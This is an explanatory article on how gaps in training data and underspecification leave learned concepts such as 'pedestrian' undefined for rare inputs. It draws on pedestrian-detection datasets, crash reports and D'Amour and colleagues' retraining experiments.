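# How gaps in training examples leave learned concepts undefined on rare inputs

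## How a detector learns what a pedestrian is

Machine-learning systems learn a concept such as "pedestrian" from examples that people have labelled, and no collection of examples includes every kind of thing the concept covers. A coverage gap is a kind of input that belongs to the concept but is absent or scarce in the examples. For a driver's purposes, a wheelchair user and a man lying in the road are both pedestrians, but a car with cameras can drive around a city for weeks and record very few of either. A trained system may handle such inputs correctly, but how it responds depends partly on chance details of its training. Researchers disagree about why systems fail on these inputs and what developers should do about it. Most of the evidence comes from automated driving, where crash investigators and academic testers have documented the failures in the most detail.

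A detector is a model that takes in an image, draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1.

### Learning from labelled boxes

Developers teach a detector their target concept, here every person on or near the road, by giving it labelled examples rather than a written definition. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) describes how this was done for 5,000 street images from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. An annotator drew a line from the top of each pedestrian's head to the point midway between the feet, and software turned the line into a box whose width was 0.41 of its height. Each box is a positive example, a training input labelled as belonging to the target concept. Most of what lies outside the boxes counts as background.

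Sloppy labelling is probably not the main source of trouble. For nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, a contractor drew the boxes and the dataset's own team checked them again (Fong, Liong and colleagues, *nuScenes Revisited*, 2025). The team also rendered every scene as a video and caught several missing annotations that way.

Training then adjusts the detector's weights, the millions of internal numbers that determine its output. The software runs the model on a batch of labelled images, computes a loss (a number that grows as the predicted boxes depart from the annotators' boxes) and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, allowed up to 50,000 such steps for each detector they trained. The quantity that goes down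 is an average. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write it as

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

where $f$ is the model, $X$ an input, $Y$ its label, $\ell$ the loss and $P$ the source from which the developers drew their data. In practice the software averages over whatever examples it has. If one training image in a thousand shows a wheelchair user, those images supply roughly a thousandth of the push on the weights, or somewhat more while the model still gets them wrong, since their loss is then larger.

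Developers hold back some data to test the detector on new images. Zhang and colleagues put images from 18 cities in the training set, three in a validation set for tuning and six in a held-out test set. D'Amour and colleagues describe a good score on held-out data as a guarantee about aggregate performance on further data from the same source. The guarantee does not cover data from other sources or any particular group within the same source. A group here is a subset of inputs that share some property, such as images of children or of people seen from the side.

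### When a person counts as found

Scoring a detector requires a rule for deciding whether a predicted box and an annotator's box mark the same person, because the two almost never match to the pixel. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) follow standard practice and count a person as detected when the IoU exceeds 50%.

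Take an annotator's box 41 pixels wide and 100 tall, and a predicted box of the same size that sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 31 of the 51 pixel columns they span, so the IoU is 0.61 and the person counts as found. Move the predicted box to 20 pixels off and the IoU drops to 21/61, or 0.34. Now the person is a miss (a false negative), and the stray box is a false positive as well. The miss rate is the share of people actually present whom the detector fails to mark:

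$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{TP + FN}$$

with $TP$ the number of people found and $FN$ the number missed.

A detector's miss rate means little unless the confidence threshold is also given. Detectors output many doubtful boxes, and the operator discards those that score below the threshold. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on about 195,000 labelled pedestrians from 31 European cities and varied the threshold. With the same weights and images, one of them, ALFNet, missed 7.2% of people with no threshold, 34.1% at a threshold of 0.25, 43.9% at 0.5 and 60.6% at 0.75. Cascade R-CNN, a more robust model, went from 1.2% to 10.8% over the same range.

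Keeping every box would not solve the problem, because the car may brake for false positives. Feifel and colleagues call boxes unrelated to any real person "ghost detections" and consider them the most disruptive kind of false positive. Benchmarks therefore tend to report a log-average miss rate. The tester measures the miss rate at nine thresholds, chosen so that the detector produces between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image, and takes the geometric mean of the nine results.

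Benchmarks also exclude some pedestrians from scoring. The "reasonable" subset of CityPersons keeps only pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel and colleagues show a street scene in which this filter drops a person standing directly in front of the car. They estimate that an adult 22 metres away, about the stopping distance at 30 km/h, is about 190 pixels tall in these images, so the person was almost certainly tall enough and was presumably dropped because something hid part of the body. A detector could miss that person without lowering its standard score.

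### Three rules that fit the same walkers

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 upright walkers, with lamp posts, bins and parked cars as background. A model trained on it might learn a rule equivalent to "upright shape with two legs", "head above shoulders", or "any human being", which is the rule the developers wanted. Each rule marks every walker and none of the background objects, so its training loss is zero. Each also misses no one in a held-out set of walkers from the same streets. The rules differ only on people who are unlike these walkers.

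| Input | "Upright shape with two legs" | "Head above shoulders" | "Any human being" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright walker | found | found | found |
| Wheelchair user | missed | found | found |
| Person lying in the road | missed | missed | found |

The training loss does not favour one rule over another when both fit the training examples equally well, a problem D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. Adding wheelchair users to the training set would eliminate the two-legs rule, but "head above shoulders" and "any human being" would still fit the examples equally well, so a person lying in the road would be no safer than before.

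Negative examples could also help rule out wrong rules. A shop-window mannequin has two legs and a head above its shoulders but is not a human being, so a training set that labelled mannequins as background would provide evidence against both of the wrong rules. The CityPersons annotators instead marked mannequins, statues and people on posters as regions to ignore. The training procedure avoids sampling these regions, and the scoring skips them. This is a sensible way to keep confusing material out of a benchmark, but it also discards evidence about which rule a model has learned.

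Real networks follow rules too complex to state in five words, and their outputs are graded. A detector may well label a wheelchair user a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.3. Whether that counts as a detection or a miss depends on the threshold, which the developers probably chose by looking at people walking.

### What an average hides

Even when the test data include unusual people, the overall miss rate can hide how often the detector misses them. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 people, 100 of whom belong to a small group, and the detector misses 60% of that group and 10% of everyone else. It misses 60 people in the group and 990 others, so its overall miss rate is 10.5%. That rate would be 10.0% if the detector missed only 10% of the group, and 10.9% if it missed the whole group.

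In general, if a group makes up a share $p$ of the people and has miss rate $m_g$, while the rest have miss rate $m_r$, the overall rate is

$$m = (1-p)\,m_r + p\,m_g$$

and the group's disadvantage adds only $p\,(m_g - m_r)$ to it. Developers who choose between models on $m$ alone can therefore pick the wrong one. Let a new version miss 9% of the majority and all of the small group. Its overall miss rate is 9.9%, an improvement on 10.5%, and a leaderboard would rank it higher.

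The obvious remedy is to compute the miss rate for each group, but datasets seldom record who belongs to which group. Li and colleagues had to label age by hand on the four test sets they used. They counted 19,524 adults and 591 children, so children were about 3% of the total. The night-time set had 68 children, so missing one more or one fewer changes the group's miss rate by 1.5 percentage points. Groups that are scarce in the training set tend to be scarce in the held-out test set too, because both come from the same drives, so developers get the least precise miss rates for the groups where they most need precision.

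### Absent, scarce and undefined

The holes in a training set come in three kinds, which call for different repairs.

Some inputs are missing from the data entirely. If no one was lying in the road when the camera car drove past, neither the training set nor a test set from the same drives will include an example. No score computed from those data can reveal the gap, even if it is broken down by group.

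Other kinds of pedestrian are present but scarce. According to the *data card nuScenes*, a summary of that dataset's statistics, annotators drew 208,240 boxes around adults, 2,066 around children, 503 in the wheelchair category and 395 for personal mobility devices. The last three groups are rare in ordinary data collection but may be common where a detector is used, such as near a hospital or a primary school.

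The remaining gaps are categories that the designers never defined, or defined in a way that excludes certain people. A shortage of examples can cause this directly. The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, explains that the team merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations before setting the detection task. Children went into "pedestrian", where they make up about 0.9% of the boxes, close to the 1% in the invented example above. Wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices went into "void", so a model can top the nuScenes leaderboard without detecting any of them. Fong and colleagues point out that the leaderboard averages its score over classes, which stops researchers from tuning for cars and neglecting everything else, as had happened with the older KITTI dataset. Averaging protects a rare class only if the class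 was kept, so it doesn't protect children, who are now a small part of a common class.

CityPersons defines a "pedestrian" as someone walking, running or standing, which covers 83% of the people in its images. Sitting people (5%) and people in unusual postures have separate labels, and Zhang and colleagues exclude both groups from the standard evaluation, so a detector's score does not depend on whether it finds them. A wheelchair user would presumably count as sitting. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), by contrast, labels a wheelchair user as a "rider" and gives the wheelchair a separate box. Collecting more images would not close this gap unless the labelling rules changed, because new photographs of wheelchair users labelled by the CityPersons rules would add no positive examples of a pedestrian.

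### The stages after detection

A missed detection does not necessarily cause a collision, because detection is only one stage in an automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report*, prepared after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, describes the stages in that car's system. Lidar (laser ranging), radar and cameras detected an object. The software tracked it, calculated its heading and speed, and classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then assigned the object a goal, such as travelling along its lane, and generated possible paths from the goal and the tracking history. If a path crossed the car's own, the software changed the motion plan or started hazard avoidance, which could include braking.

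These later stages can also lack categories, a gap that even a flawless detector would not fill. Uber's software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and assumed they would stay where they were. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could extrapolate a path from their observed speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

Current systems separate the stages less sharply. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and richer internal signals, another that predicts what other road users will do and proposes trajectories, and a separate layer that checks the trajectories before the car follows them. Waymo can train the components jointly, so they are no longer independent modules. Some competitors go further and rely on a single "end-to-end"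 model. A Waymo vice president called this trend risky in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), though Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so. Waymo also calls sensors of several kinds "indispensable" in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). A car with lidar may register a person whom a camera-only detector misses, and the miss rates that Li and Khoshkdahan and their colleagues report are for detectors working on single camera images.

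Tracking over time can make up for a missed detection, since a person missed in one image may be detected in the next. How much this helps depends on why the detector missed. If misses were independent, a detector with a 10% miss rate would miss a person in five successive images about once in 100,000 times, and one with a 60% miss rate about once in thirteen. Misses caused by a coverage gap are unlikely to be independent. A model that never learned to mark someone lying down will probably miss that person in all five images for the same reason, leaving the tracker without any detections to use.

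## The view that detectors fail because examples are missing

One explanation for such a miss is that the training set contained too few people lying down, and that more would have prevented it. Many researchers who build datasets for neglected groups take this view. In *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, Sharma, Hade and Tian (2022) gathered 2,000 public-domain images and labeled children, elderly people and disabled people separately. They wrote that bias against such pedestrians has "less to do with the model architecture than the data used for ...". A King's College London press release on an early version of the study by Li and colleagues, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), also gives skewed image collections as "a major cause" of the gaps in detection.

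Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) make the more general argument in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, using hospital and census data. They argue that when a model errs more on one group because the sample is too small, developers should collect more data rather than constrain the model, since a constraint may equalise the errors but make the model less accurate. If they are right, the safety of wheelchair users depends largely on how much developers spend on collecting data.

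### How a small share weakens training

A model's average loss over a whole population is a weighted sum over groups, as Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write it:

$$R = \sum_g \gamma_g R_g$$

where $\gamma_g$ is the group's share of the population and $R_g$ the average loss on that group. The loss that training lowers has the same form, but with the group's share of the training set, $\alpha_g$, in place of $\gamma_g$. The nuScenes annotators drew about 100 adult boxes for every child box. In an unweighted loss, a change in the weights that lowers the loss on each adult box by 0.01 therefore reduces the total unless it raises the loss on each child box by more than about 1. Often no such conflict arises, because much of what helps a detector find adults also helps it find children. Where the two do conflict, the adults nearly always win.

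A small group provides less information and also has less influence on the training loss, and people often confuse these two disadvantages. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, studied a US driving dataset with roughly 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned pedestrians. They point out that the larger group has up to 3.5 times the impact on the loss, and that this follows from how developers designed the loss, not from a lack of information. Changing the loss can correct the low emphasis on the smaller group, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about what members of that group look like, which is greater with a few hundred examples than with a few thousand.

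Rolf and colleagues model the effect of quantity with a scaling law, in which the loss on a group is approximately

$$\sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and $n$ is the total number. The first term shrinks as examples from the group are added, the second term shrinks as examples from anyone are added, and $\delta_g$ is a floor that remains however much data there is. If $p$ is one half, going from 100 wheelchair users to 400 halves the first term, while adding 300 walkers to 200,000 changes almost nothing.

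If the parameters are the same for every group, these diminishing returns mean that even a developer who cares only about average loss over the whole population should over-represent minorities in the training set. The best shares are proportional to $\gamma_g^{1/(p+1)}$, so with $p = 1$ a group that makes up 1% of the population should supply about 9% of the training set.

### People without labels count as background

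A detector may not learn to find wheelchair users who appear in its training images if the annotators drew no boxes around them. Many detectors use one network to propose regions that might contain an object and a second to classify each region. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) describes the usual rule for training the second network. A region is positive if it overlaps an annotator's box by more than a set amount, such as 0.5, and negative otherwise. A wheelchair user without a box therefore becomes an example of background. Because the first network has already discarded most of the empty street, regions showing an unlabelled person are prominent among those that remain and contribute substantially to the weight updates.

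Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, call the result a "confusing learning signal". Suppose the images show 100 wheelchair users who look much alike, and the annotators boxed 40 of them. The standard classification loss is lowest when the model gives all 100 a confidence of 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses every one, including the 40 with boxes. If the annotators had boxed none, the best confidence would be zero. The developers might then have done better to delete the images and hope that what the model learned from people walking carried over to wheelchair users.

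Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss*, consider detectors that skip the proposal stage more exposed to this problem, but it is measurable in two-stage detectors too. When the CityPersons team stopped a detector from sampling ambiguous regions as background, its log-average miss rate on an older benchmark fell from 12.70% to 11.37%. In their own dataset, they also excluded sitting people from the background samples, so the model isn't trained either to detect those people or to ignore them.

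Other datasets can teach a detector to treat some people as background. This happens to wheelchair users when a developer trains on the standard *nuScenes* classes without masking out the "void" boxes. It can also happen with a dataset made for vulnerable pedestrians. Sharma and colleagues left people in the distance unlabelled when they could not tell which category applied, so as not to "mislead the detectors", but the standard loss treats those unlabelled people as background too.

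### Whom the camera meets

Ordinary recording does not sample the population evenly. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) labelled 589 pedestrians in a French collection of urban photographs and found that 7% were children, although about 18% of France's population was under 15. He suggests this is because children are often in school during working hours, when photographers are out. Location also affects who is recorded. Li and colleagues did not label skin tone in their three European test sets because so few darker-skinned people appeared in them. They also left fog and snow out of their weather comparison for lack of images.

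Even perfectly even sampling would not supply the rarest inputs. Take a posture that one person in 10,000 adopts, and a training set of 20,000 people, close to the 19,654 in the CityPersons training set. The expected number of examples is two. The chance of getting none at all is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{20{,}000} \approx e^{-2} \approx 13.5\%$$

and the chance of getting at most one is about 41%. If fifty different postures are each this rare, about seven of them will be missing from the set, and the developers will not know which seven. The validation set is worse off. CityPersons has 3,938 people in it, so any one of these postures is absent with a probability of 67%.

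Collecting more images of the same kind adds examples of the posture slowly. To expect 100 examples, a team would need a million people, or about 143,000 images at the CityPersons density of seven people per image. This assumes that each person appears only once, which is false for video. The training images of the older Caltech benchmark contain only 1,273 different pedestrians, many of them repeated across frames, and a sample of that many people would have an 88% chance of containing no examples of the posture.

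### What each remedy assumes

The most direct remedy is to film the people missing from the training data. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, argue that users of mobility aids need dedicated datasets because they are few and more vulnerable than other road users. Their dataset has more than 28,000 images, but these all come from 35 minutes of video shot on one day in a Montréal car park. Graduate students who did not normally use mobility aids took turns with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. Collecting data this way assumes that actors move and sit as real users do, and that seven aids can represent the rest.

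That second assumption is doubtful for wheelchairs, which differ in frame, propulsion and appearance. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* that existing datasets record only that a wheelchair is present. They provide 467 images that distinguish configurations, but only for testing. A team can add the missing wheelchair images to its training data and still have no images of powered chairs. Real wheelchair users would make better subjects than students, but Rolf and colleagues warn that seeking out particular groups can subject them to surveillance or bypass their consent. Brandão adds that some countries may restrict photographing children.

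A developer with a large archive of recordings can instead search it for rare examples. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, estimate how densely training examples surround each new object in the model's internal feature space, and send objects from sparse regions to annotators. They look for rarity rather than difficulty because they attribute rarity to a lack of data and difficulty to ambiguity in the problem itself. They report a 30.97% improvement on rare objects. No one has to name the missing group beforehand, but the method assumes that the cars have already driven past such people and that the model's features distinguish them from everyone else.

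Reweighting changes how much each example counts without changing the data. In importance weighting, each example gets a weight of $\gamma_g/\alpha_g$, its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the training set. This corrects for skewed collection, such as the shortage of children in data collected during school hours. It does nothing for a group that is as rare in the data as it is on the street, because the weight is then 1. Group distributionally robust optimisation, a stricter method, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, whatever its size.

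Either way, developers need a group label on every training example, and these labels are expensive. Wilson and colleagues had three online workers label the skin tone of each of 4,979 pedestrians and obtained an agreed label for 3,513. Reweighting also assumes that the existing examples represent the group. If 20 wheelchair users are each given a weight of 100, a model may learn their coats and the streets behind them. Reweighting can't help a group with no examples. Rolf and colleagues found that weighting could help under-represented groups, though less than a well-chosen training set would have.

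Synthetic images could supply examples that would be dangerous or unlawful to film, such as a child lying in the road at night. The older method is to render people in a graphics engine, as WheelPose does for wheelchair users. *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* (2026) notes that rendered images often differ enough from photographs to limit how well a model's learning transfers to real scenes. It favours a newer method, in which an image-editing model alters a real photograph according to written instructions. *Safety-oriented sidewalk and road segmentation for smartphone-based assistive navigation* (2026) reports that generated street scenes can have unrealistic textures, inaccurate boundaries and labels that do not match the picture. The editing model may also have been trained on few images of wheelchair users, in which case it would have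 the same gap as the detector.

Li and colleagues suggest using synthetic images to reduce bias, but they chose not to test detectors on generated images because these can look unnatural. Both choices are defensible, because a flawed image may still help in training even if it would make a test result wrong. Detectors trained on synthetic images of people still need to be tested on real ones to find out whether the training reduced bias.

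### Rare, or hard for another reason

The people whom detectors miss may be hard to detect as well as rare, although the discussion above assumes that rarity is the cause. Brandão raises this objection to his own explanation, noting that detectors do badly on small boxes and that children are small and run, bend down and sit more than adults do. A skewed dataset also doesn't always produce a gap. The later version of the study by Li and colleagues reports no significant average difference by skin tone. The detectors that Sharma and colleagues trained generally scored highest on disabled people, even though disabled people had far fewer boxes than non-vulnerable adults. This is perhaps because wheelchairs and canes have regular shapes.

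Li and colleagues favour size as an explanation for the age gap. They note that the children's boxes and the boxes the detectors missed were all under 400 pixels tall. This is weak evidence, because the box of an adult only 22 metres away is also well under that height. They also removed up to 80% of the adults from the test data, and the gap remained, so the unbalanced test set did not cause it. This test cannot show whether scarcity in training caused the gap, because the detectors did not change.

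A better comparison matches each child with an adult who is equally tall in pixels and therefore further from the camera. Khoshkdahan and colleagues similarly controlled for box height when they compared poses. If detectors still do worse on children, size alone doesn't explain the gap, although posture might. The test sets that Li's team labelled contain 591 children, so matching on posture, visibility and lighting as well would soon leave too few to compare.

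A more direct test is to train on increasing numbers of examples from a group and plot the error. Chen and colleagues divide a group's error into bias (the model family cannot fit the group), variance (the result depends on which examples happened to be in the training set) and noise (the input does not contain enough information). More examples reduce variance but not noise. Suppose one group's miss rate follows $0.05 + 2/\sqrt{n_g}$ and another's follows $0.20 + 0.5/\sqrt{n_g}$. With 100 examples each, both miss rates are 25%. With 2,500 each, the first falls to 9% but the second only to 21%, so for the second group developers would do better to buy a sharper camera or add lidar than to collect more examples.

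Real curves are harder to read, and Chen and colleagues admit that the floor is difficult to estimate from samples of practical size. The test set must also be large. Wilson and colleagues calculated that they would need about 4,000 darker-skinned pedestrians to confirm a gap of five points in average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, but they had 100.

Experiments of this kind in neighbouring fields have given mixed results. In face detection, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) found in *WIDER-FAIR* that leaving Black faces out of training widened the disparity between groups more than leaving out any other group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the size of the training set fixed and raised one group's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether or not it had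 trained on any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it had trained on none from that source.

Alloula and colleagues attribute the difference to the pre-trained model that developers start from. If that model's internal representation mixes two groups, examples of one serve for the other. Otherwise, each group needs its own examples. By that account, extra images of wheelchair users would help most where the starting model represents them very differently from walkers, and a developer could check this before paying to collect more images. However, their experiments covered yes-or-no classification of images and text, while a pedestrian detector also has to find the person in the scene.

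## The view that examples alone do not settle the concept

Some researchers think that collecting more examples reduces this problem but does not remove it. Many models can score equally well on both the training set and the standard test, just as the three rules fitted the same walkers. Chance details of training then determine which model the developers get. One example is the random seed, a number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. If this view is right, two companies with identical data and code could ship cars that respond differently to a man lying in the road, and neither would learn of it from its test results.

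### How many models can tie

D'Amour and colleagues treat underspecification as a property of a pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models the pipeline could return, $R_P(f)$ the expected error of model $f$ on data from the training source $P$, and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance. The tied models are those within $\varepsilon$ of the best:

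$$\mathcal{F}^*_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{h \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(h) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

The pipeline is underspecified when this set contains models that behave very differently on inputs from elsewhere. Statisticians call the set a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) uses the name for models that are about equally accurate but differ in individual predictions.

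A short calculation shows how much room a small group leaves. Take two models $f$ and $g$ that give the same output on every input outside a group $G$, and let $G$ make up a share $p$ of the data. Count each wrong output as a loss of 1 and each right one as 0. The losses cancel everywhere outside $G$, so

$$|R_P(f) - R_P(g)| = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell_f - \ell_g)\,\mathbf{1}_G\big]\right| \le p$$

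The difference in test error reaches $p$ only if one model is right about the whole group and the other is wrong about all of it. If each is right about a different half, they disagree on every member of the group but have the same test error.

Suppose there are ten unusual postures, each adopted by one person in 10,000. A model could be right or wrong about each independently, which gives 1,024 combinations. The best and worst of these differ by 0.1 percentage points in test error. That is about as much as accuracy varied between reruns in D'Amour and colleagues' image experiments, so developers would have no reason to investigate the difference.

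The bound shows how much disagreement a test permits, but not whether training produces any. Even if a flexible network can represent all 1,024 combinations, training could produce the same one every time.

### Shortcuts that pay and shortcuts that don't

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the label in the training data but isn't what the developers meant. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two causes, one of which they call structural failure. For example, some skin-lesion images contain ink marks that doctors drew around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carry information that may not be visible in the skin, so the most accurate model on those data has to use them. This failure should recur however often the developers retrain.

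A detector that learned the two-legs rule is different, because a rule that includes wheelchair users would score at least as well. Retraining with a new seed might fix the fault or produce a different one.

Retraining a model several times is an easy way to test whether the training data determine the concept. If the copies fail on different people, the data did not determine it for those people. If they all fail on the same people, the result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a structural conflict or a tendency that every copy shares.

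The distinction also affects whether fixing a model lowers its score on the standard test. Removing a shortcut that raises the score brings the score back down. When several models are tied, developers can add a requirement that picks out the good ones without lowering the score. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) takes this approach with an underspecified prostate cancer model, using what clinicians have learned from experience to constrain it.

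### An epidemic with two futures

D'Amour and colleagues begin with a model simple enough to solve on paper. It divides a population of $N$ people into those susceptible to a disease ($S$), those infected ($I$) and those recovered. The number infected changes as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts reveal that difference and nothing else about the two parameters.

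An observed growth rate of 0.1 a day fits both a disease with $\beta = 1.1$ and $D = 1$ and one with $\beta = 0.15$ and $D = 20$. Infections peak at about 0.4% of the population in the first case and about 30% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, and found that the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$. Epidemiologists choose between such fits using outside knowledge, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus, because more early case counts of the same kind would not help.

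The next illustration is closer to a neural network, with one hidden layer of fixed random weights and an output layer that training adjusts. D'Amour and colleagues analysed the limit in which the numbers of neurons, inputs and examples all grow large. In that limit, two networks with different random weights have indistinguishable error on ordinary data, but a small shift of the inputs can roughly triple either network's error while barely affecting the other's. Someone has to choose that shift deliberately, so the result doesn't imply that ordinary streets contain such shifts.

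One example comes from real genetic data and involves no adversary. Many genetic variants occur together so reliably that a model can use any one of them in place of its neighbours. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure from UK Biobank records, each using a different selection of these interchangeable variants. The models were about equally accurate on British participants, but their accuracy varied far more on participants whom the study classed as "non-British". A model's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (a correlation of 0.135). In the second group, the standard method of choosing variants did no better than random choice.

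### Retraining with a new seed

In each of the larger experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network many times, checked that the copies performed equally well on the standard test, and then ran them on stress tests, whose inputs differ from the training data in a known way. For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common classifier, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from the same pre-trained weights, varying the seed and how they initialised the new weights. The image stress tests were ImageNet-C, which corrupts the standard ImageNet pictures, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings and positions.

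| Test | ResNet-50 accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the results follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 ResNets would be about half a point apart on the standard test and about 11 points apart on pixelated images. The standard score didn't help identify the models that did better on ImageNet-C, since its correlation with each ImageNet-C score was too weak to distinguish from zero.

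However, the effect is large for pixelation but slight for brightness and ObjectNet. The corruptions were at their most severe setting, where a ResNet gets most images wrong anyway. The average also does not show some of the disagreement between models. Two ResNets with nearly identical accuracy gave different answers on 16% of standard images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

The medical results support the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-condition model varied in accuracy across skin types, but sampling noise could explain most of that variation. It looked systematic for only one skin type, which had 798 images (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

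For language, the researchers pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. When the task was to decide which person a pronoun refers to, all 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. But the correlation between a model's choices and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On a sentence-similarity task, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some models therefore relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, and it was almost impossible to identify them from their accuracy.

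The same 100-model design was also used for a task in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another. Accuracy ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4% on the standard test but varied much more on most stress tests. One stress test, HANS, uses pairs of sentences with the same words but different meanings, such as "the doctor paid the actor" and "the actor paid the doctor". The correlation between models' scores on the standard test and on HANS was 0.07. Scores on different stress tests were also mostly unrelated to each other.

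The last case used hospital records from 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, using three kinds of network with five random seeds each, then shifted the recorded time of day and removed some laboratory tests. Performance fell and varied more between models. Two models that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients. A version trained without time stamps did just as well on the standard test, which suggests that the models could have done without the time of day.

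The experiments establish that tied models are common in several fields and that the random seed can determine which one training produces. But none of these networks was a pedestrian detector, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the seed affects a person in the road.

### What later experiments confirm and limit

ResNet-50 and BERT are now old models, but the finding has held up. The clearest confirmation comes from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets. Every positive example had properly nested brackets, as in "(())", and therefore equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Every negative example failed both conditions. A model could therefore get a perfect score either by comparing the counts or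 by checking the nesting.

All 270 models scored at least 99% on the standard test. The researchers then tried strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. Some models accepted nearly all of these strings, some rejected most of them, and a third group seemed to classify them by the first bracket alone. A model that always used that rule would have failed the standard test, so those models must have used it only on unfamiliar strings.

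However, the biggest factors were the number of layers and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, rather than chance. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while networks with two or three could learn either rule, depending partly on the seed. So some of what looks like chance results from design decisions that developers didn't realise they were making, and they may be able to control it. Attention patterns, which show how heavily a network draws on each bracket, also helped predict which rule it had learned, when measured only on ordinary strings.

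Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, returned to the sentence-implication task with two newer families of language models, OPT and OLMo2. They tracked whether each model, during fine-tuning, did better or worse on seven stress tests than its standard accuracy would predict. They found no consistent pattern. Doing unexpectedly well on one test went with doing well on a second for some models and badly for others, and the relationship was no more consistent in larger models, up to about 30 billion parameters. One version of OPT scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar test and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%.

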